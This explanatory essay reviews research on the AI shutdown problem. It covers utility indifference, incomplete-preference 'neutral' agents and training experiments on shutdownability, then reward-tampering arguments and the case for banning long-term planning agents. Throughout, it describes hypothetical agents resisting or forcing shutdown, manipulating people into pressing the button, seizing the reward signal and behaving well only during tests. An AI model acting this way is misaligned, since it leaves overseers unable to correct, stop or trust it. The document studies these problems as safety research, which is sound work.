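People often have to act on a model before anyone can confirm it, and how much support the model needs depends on what they use it for. A theorist who uses a misleading model to choose a research question may waste a year, but the loss is mostly hers, and she can drop the question when she learns more. She needs only a question whose answer would be worth having if the model applied. An engineer who uses a model to choose a design needs evidence that the design works in machines like the ones she is building, and that it works better than the alternatives. When a government uses a model to restrict what other people may build, the burden falls on people who may not accept the model. The government needs a defensible estimate of how likely the model is to apply, and of what people would lose from the restriction if it doesn't.

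### The shutdown button as a research question

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied the shutdown problem because it is a small version of the larger problem of building agents that cooperate when people try to correct them. They did not expect anyone to install the model's shutdown button on a real machine. In the model, the agent acts, the programmers choose whether to press the button, and the agent sees their choice and acts once more. The programmers have one utility function for ordinary work, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two so that the agent shuts down on command without trying to prevent or cause the command. They also want it to build other machines only if those machines obey shutdown commands too, and to do its ordinary work as well as it can within these limits.

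The obvious way to combine the two functions is to use the first if nobody presses the button and the second if somebody does. Suppose the agent's work is worth 10 and there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody will press the button. The agent can lower this chance to 10 per cent or raise it to 90 per cent, but either change reduces the value of its work to 9.

| Utility of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make pressing less likely | Make pressing more likely |
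|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent leaves the button alone only in the middle row, where shutting down is worth as much as working. Soares and colleagues proved more generally that the agent will interfere if the value of shutdown is too low or too high. A designer also can't set the balance just once, because a sudden improvement in the agent's prospects gives it a reason to prevent shutdown.

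Stuart Armstrong's method, utility indifference, adjusts the balance automatically. If somebody presses the button, the agent gets the utility of shutting down plus a correction:

correction = (expected utility of work if nobody presses) − (expected utility of shutdown if somebody presses).

The agent then expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that it shuts down when told, and that it won't sacrifice any of its work to change the chance of being told to shut down.

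Unfortunately, the agent also won't sacrifice any of its work to keep other machines under control. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machinery obey the shutdown button takes even a moment longer, the agent won't do it, because the correction compensates it for whatever goes wrong after a shutdown. Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, but it leads agents to act as if they had false beliefs, for example by taking bad gambles.

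In the other failure, the agent acts as if pressing the button after bad luck could prevent the bad luck. Suppose it gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected utility from just watching the toss is 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected utility given that nobody presses it is 10. The correction gives the agent the same 10 when the arm presses the button, so the agent builds the arm.

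These results are useful to researchers although no such agent exists. Anyone who claims that utility indifference makes every agent safe to switch off has to explain the example with one coin and one arm. A faster computer would not solve the problem, because the agent in that example already reasons perfectly. Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody had a solution, and that one might require giving up utility maximisation altogether.

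### Incomplete preferences as a design

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved three theorems that generalise the difficulty. They suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent a press of the shutdown button, even if they have to give something up to do so. According to an earlier abstract of the same work, more patient agents will give up more.

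In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) counts six conditions behind the first theorem. The agent's preferences must be transitive and must not depend on which other options are available. It must prefer a higher chance of something better, and must not mind when probability moves between outcomes it finds equally good. It must plan by working backwards from what it would do later. Finally, it must not care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what follows. Such an agent will prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed to what it expects with the button pressed.

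The theorem therefore does not apply to an agent that has no preference between the two. An agent with complete preferences could lack a preference only by being exactly indifferent, and the smallest improvement to either option would end that indifference. A gap in an agent's preferences can survive small changes, as with the traveller who still can't rank Cardiff and Bangkok after somebody adds a fee to one of them. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. Such an agent would care how well it does within a short run or a long one, but would have no preference between short and long.

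Together with some other conditions, this implies what Thornley calls neutrality: roughly, the agent never gives anything up to change the chances of being shut down at one time rather than another. *Towards shutdownable agents* gives the example of an agent summarising a legal case. There is a 65 per cent chance that somebody will shut it down early, when its summary would score 3 out of 10, and a 35 per cent chance of a later shutdown, when it would score 9. Its expected score is (0.65 × 3) + (0.35 × 9) = 5.1. It could spend time on a script that changes the chances to 25 and 75 per cent, but its summary would then score only 1 or 7, for an expected score of (0.25 × 1) + (0.75 × 7) = 5.5. An expected-utility maximiser would write the script, but a neutral agent wouldn't, because the script makes the summary worse whether the shutdown comes early or late.

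### What only the experiments could show

The theory says nothing about whether engineers can produce such an agent by training. Thornley and colleagues, in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, tried this first with simple programs that collect coins on a grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, then used neural networks and many different grids. Each grid has a button that delays shutdown, and the agent plays it repeatedly without remembering earlier runs. Its reward in run i is

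λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where c is the value of the coins it collects, m is the most it could have collected in a run of that length, k is the number of possible lengths, and a is how often it has already chosen this length. The researchers set λ to 0.9. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent chose the long one in its first two runs. In the third run, its reward for a long run is multiplied by 0.9^(2 − 1) = 0.9, and for a short run by 0.9^(0 − 1), or about 1.11. It would do best to alternate, but it can't remember what it chose last time. The best it can do is choose a length at random and then collect as much as possible. Thornley and colleagues had proved that every optimal policy for this reward does exactly that.

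Real training may not find an optimal policy, so Cullen and colleagues tested the trained systems on tasks they had not seen. Neutrality is the average information, in bits, in a system's choice of length. With two lengths, an even split scores 1, and picking one length five times in six scores 0.65. Usefulness is the system's score as a share of the best possible score for the length it chose. The table compares this training with ordinary training. PPO and A2C refer to systems trained with those standard reward-based methods, and the other four systems are language models.

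| System | Neutrality, ordinary training | Neutrality, new training | Usefulness, ordinary training | Usefulness, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid agent (PPO) | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Grid agent (A2C) | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

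Nobody could have derived these numbers from the theorem. The grid agents even became more useful on new grids, which surprised the researchers. They suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from memorising their training grids.

Cullen and colleagues also had to correct their language-model results. In a version from July 2026, they reported that the training roughly halved the probability that a language model would give something up to influence its shutdown, from 0.62 to 0.30 in one case and from 0.42 to 0.23 in another. They later found that the order of the options had partly produced some of their earlier results, so they repeated the experiments with larger language models, random ordering and some written reasoning before each answer. The table's language-model figures come from the 7 October 2026 update to *Towards shutdownable agents*. On questions like the one about the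 legal summary, the share of answers in which the model gave something up to influence shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than after ordinary training. Where doing so brought only a small gain, the share was 17 to 27 points lower.

The effect is real, but a neutral agent would never give anything up to change when it is shut down. The language models were also answering questions about imaginary shutdowns, and their answers did not affect how long they ran. Engineers have good reason to try the method on larger systems, but not yet to rely on it for a machine that could resist them.

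### Objections to the design

Thorstad objects that a neutral agent gives up too much value. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run, or press a button and collect 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent presses the button. A neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 50.5 coins, yet it still gets the maximum usefulness score, because it is compared only with runs of the same length. Thorstad points out that the loss grows without limit as the long run becomes more valuable. But with two lengths and an even split between them, the agent can't lose more than half of what it could have earned. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely the agent would otherwise be to resist shutdown, and experiments on present systems have had mixed results.

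Thorstad also doubts that the theorem describes the dangerous case. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Likewise, a machine that prefers to keep working may prefer to stop once people ask it to, because the request is evidence that continuing would be disastrous. If it cares about people's wishes, it may also mind having disobeyed them, and then the last of the six conditions is false.

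Soares and colleagues had thought that machines uncertain about what people want would still resist some corrections. They imagine a system built to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction, whose programmers expect to control it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. It might study whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. A request to stop helps only if the machine treats it as evidence about the right thing. Thorstad's dog has learned to do this, but whether training would teach it to a very capable machine is an empirical question. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines the two approaches in a machine that tries to satisfy human preferences and may have incomplete preferences of its own.

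Another worry is that the gaps in an agent's preferences may not last. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* grants that anyone can design a fairly stupid agent with stable incomplete preferences. It is much harder to do this without limiting what the agent can do or how rich its surroundings are. Coin-collecting programs are the easy case, so they can't show whether the gaps would last in more capable agents or richer surroundings.

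In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose nearly the opposite design. They would give a machine the goal of being shut down, so that if it escapes control it will switch itself off instead of harming anyone. Soares and colleagues had warned that such a machine might threaten or manipulate people into pressing the shutdown button, as the bottom row of the first table suggests. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is less serious than it looks. Engineers can at least build small versions of both designs and compare them.

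### From a reward-seeking agent to a ban

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) imagine people who send a machine a large reward whenever the world is to their liking, and leave it to work out what they like. The machine may conclude that they like the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this. It then has a reason to take control of the reward signal.

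The machine may tamper with the signal even if it doubts that the signal itself is the goal. Suppose it assigns that possibility a probability of 10 per cent. If it tampers once, as a test, it loses 1 unit, but if the signal is the goal, it will gain 50 units from what it learns. The expected gain is 0.1 × 50 = 5 units, which exceeds the loss, so the machine runs the test. It would do so at any probability above 2 per cent.

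In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter went much further and concluded that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind. Each step towards that conclusion needs its own assumption.

| Step | Assumption that carries it | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| The machine considers both the intended goal and the signal | It learns a goal from its data, and is good enough at explaining the data to think of both | Training may leave it with habits and no such goal |
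| It takes the signal seriously as a goal | Nothing in its design strongly favours the intended goal | Designers may find a way to favour it |
| It tests the idea by tampering | Testing is cheap compared with what it might gain | A machine that cares only about the near future gains little |
| It takes control of the signal | Its possible actions are so varied that some plan will work | A machine with only a few possible actions may have no such plan |
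| People fail to stop it | An advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one if winning is possible | People may arrange things beforehand so that it can't win |
| People die | Protecting the signal takes resources that people need to live | Modest protection may be enough |

Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* lists the assumption about beating a weaker agent last, and compares the contest to playing Go against AlphaGo. The comparison is fair once people and the machine are competing on equal terms. It doesn't show that they will be, because people may be able to switch the machine off before the contest starts, which Go players can't do to their opponents.

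Cohen, Hutter and Osborne discuss several ways of avoiding the problem, such as making agents short-sighted or training them to imitate people, and they have concerns about each. The most basic objection, which concerns the first row of the table, is that trained systems may not aim at reward. Hear This Idea's interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* discusses this question. If training works as evolution did with humans, who want many things besides spreading their genes, a machine that earned high rewards may not want reward at all. It might still want something dangerous, but this argument would not be the reason to fear it.

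Two years later, Cohen, Kolt and three colleagues used the argument to argue for new laws in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024). They proposed that governments prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", strictly control the resources needed to build them, and make reporting mandatory.

The proposal needs two more assumptions. One is that planning agents generally have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, including agents not trained with rewards. The ambiguity about reward can't support this assumption, since an agent with a different kind of goal has no reward signal to seize. It has to rest on the claim that control is useful for most goals, and Gallow's and Tarsney's results show how much the usefulness of control depends on the agent's situation.

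The other assumption is that tests are unlikely to reveal the danger, because a sufficiently capable agent could recognise a test and behave well until it was over. Cohen and colleagues therefore want a ban instead of a safety inspection. The assumption is plausible for very capable agents, but it means that a good test result would not count in an agent's favour, so the case for the ban rests almost entirely on theory. Present agents have misbehaved in tests, so tests can still reveal something about agents that are worse at hiding misbehaviour. A regulator would therefore have to decide how capable is "sufficiently capable", which the model does not specify.

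*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) raises the same concern about tests, with the example of an imagined agent that behaves harmlessly until a date when it expects to be in use. But it recommends regulating agents by how autonomously they operate. An inspector can observe autonomy more easily than the capacity for long-term planning, though this criterion may miss a dangerous agent that has so far done little by itself.

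### From "if" to "then"

Philosophers had a similar argument about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, criticised both enthusiasts and opponents of using it to remove people's physical and mental limits. According to *Against nanoethics*, his complaint is that writers begin with a possibility ("if this technology is possible") and go on to consequences that seem to demand a response now. By the time they discuss the response, they no longer treat the possibility as uncertain. Nordmann also objected that "ethical concern is a scarce resource" and that present developments need it too.

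Suppose a reader gives each of the six assumptions in the table an 80 per cent chance of being true if the ones before it are. The chance that all six are true is then 0.8^6, or about 26 per cent. If she gives each an even chance, the result is 0.5^6, or about 1.6 per cent. A reader who accepts each step as "plausible" and then treats the conclusion as established has made the mistake Nordmann describes. But the proposal by Cohen and colleagues remains partly conditional, because the ban would cover only agents above some level of capability.

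The usual reply to Nordmann is that waiting for a real instance can be too dangerous, because people can't undo their own extinction the way they can recall a faulty car after the first accidents. If a harm is severe enough, it may be worth preparing for even when it is unlikely. Grunwald takes a middle position in *Explorative Nanophilosophy*. He thinks speculation has a place in reflecting on future technologies, as long as people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on and don't present it as applied ethics.

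Nordmann's criticism and the reply to it are compatible. A small probability can justify a precaution, but whoever proposes the precaution has to state the probability and keep using it.

### How likely the model has to be

Suppose a government is considering a ban that would cost 2 units in lost benefits. If the model applies and there is no ban, the harm will be 100 units. The ban would prevent this harm 80 per cent of the time, since some developers might evade it. With a probability p that the model applies, the ban is worth having when

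p × 0.8 × 100 > 2,

which means when p is above 2.5 per cent. The person who gave each of the six assumptions an 80 per cent chance should support the ban, and the person who gave each an even chance should not. The dividing line is about 54 per cent per assumption.

The calculation leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose p is 10 per cent, and a year of research would reveal whether the model applies. A ban now has an expected loss of 2 + (0.1 × 20) = 4, where 20 is the average harm that gets past the ban if the model applies. If the government waits and the model doesn't apply, it loses nothing. If the model does apply, the harm happens during the year with probability s, for a loss of 100. Otherwise the government introduces the ban late, with an expected loss of 2 + 20 = 22. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 0.1 × (100s + 22(1 − s)), which is less than 4 as long as s is below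 about 23 per cent. So even when a harm can't be undone, waiting can be the better choice if people will learn something in time.

This is why the claim about testing matters so much to Cohen and colleagues' proposal. If no test can reveal the danger before the harm occurs, the government learns nothing by waiting and should ban the agents whenever p is above 2.5 per cent. If tests can reveal it, the same probability may justify only paying for the tests.

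Now suppose that in a rival model, only these agents would prevent some other catastrophe, such as an epidemic. If the rival model applies, the ban causes 80 units of harm. If the probability of that is q, and at most one of the two models applies, the ban is worth having only if 80p is greater than 2 + 80q, so p must exceed q by more than 2.5 percentage points.

| Probability of the first model, p | Probability of the rival, q | Expected net benefit of the ban |
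|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 6 |
| 10% | 5% | 2 |
| 10% | 10% | −2 |
| 10% | 20% | −10 |

Making the harms larger does not help the government choose. If both harms are a thousand times greater, the first model alone would justify the ban at a probability of 0.0025 per cent, so almost any frightening story would justify one. With the rival model included, the cost of the ban hardly matters and the decision depends on which model is more probable. A government that has only guessed at two tiny probabilities has no good way to tell which is larger. It would do better to look for a cheaper precaution that helps under both models, such as requiring developers to report what they are building.
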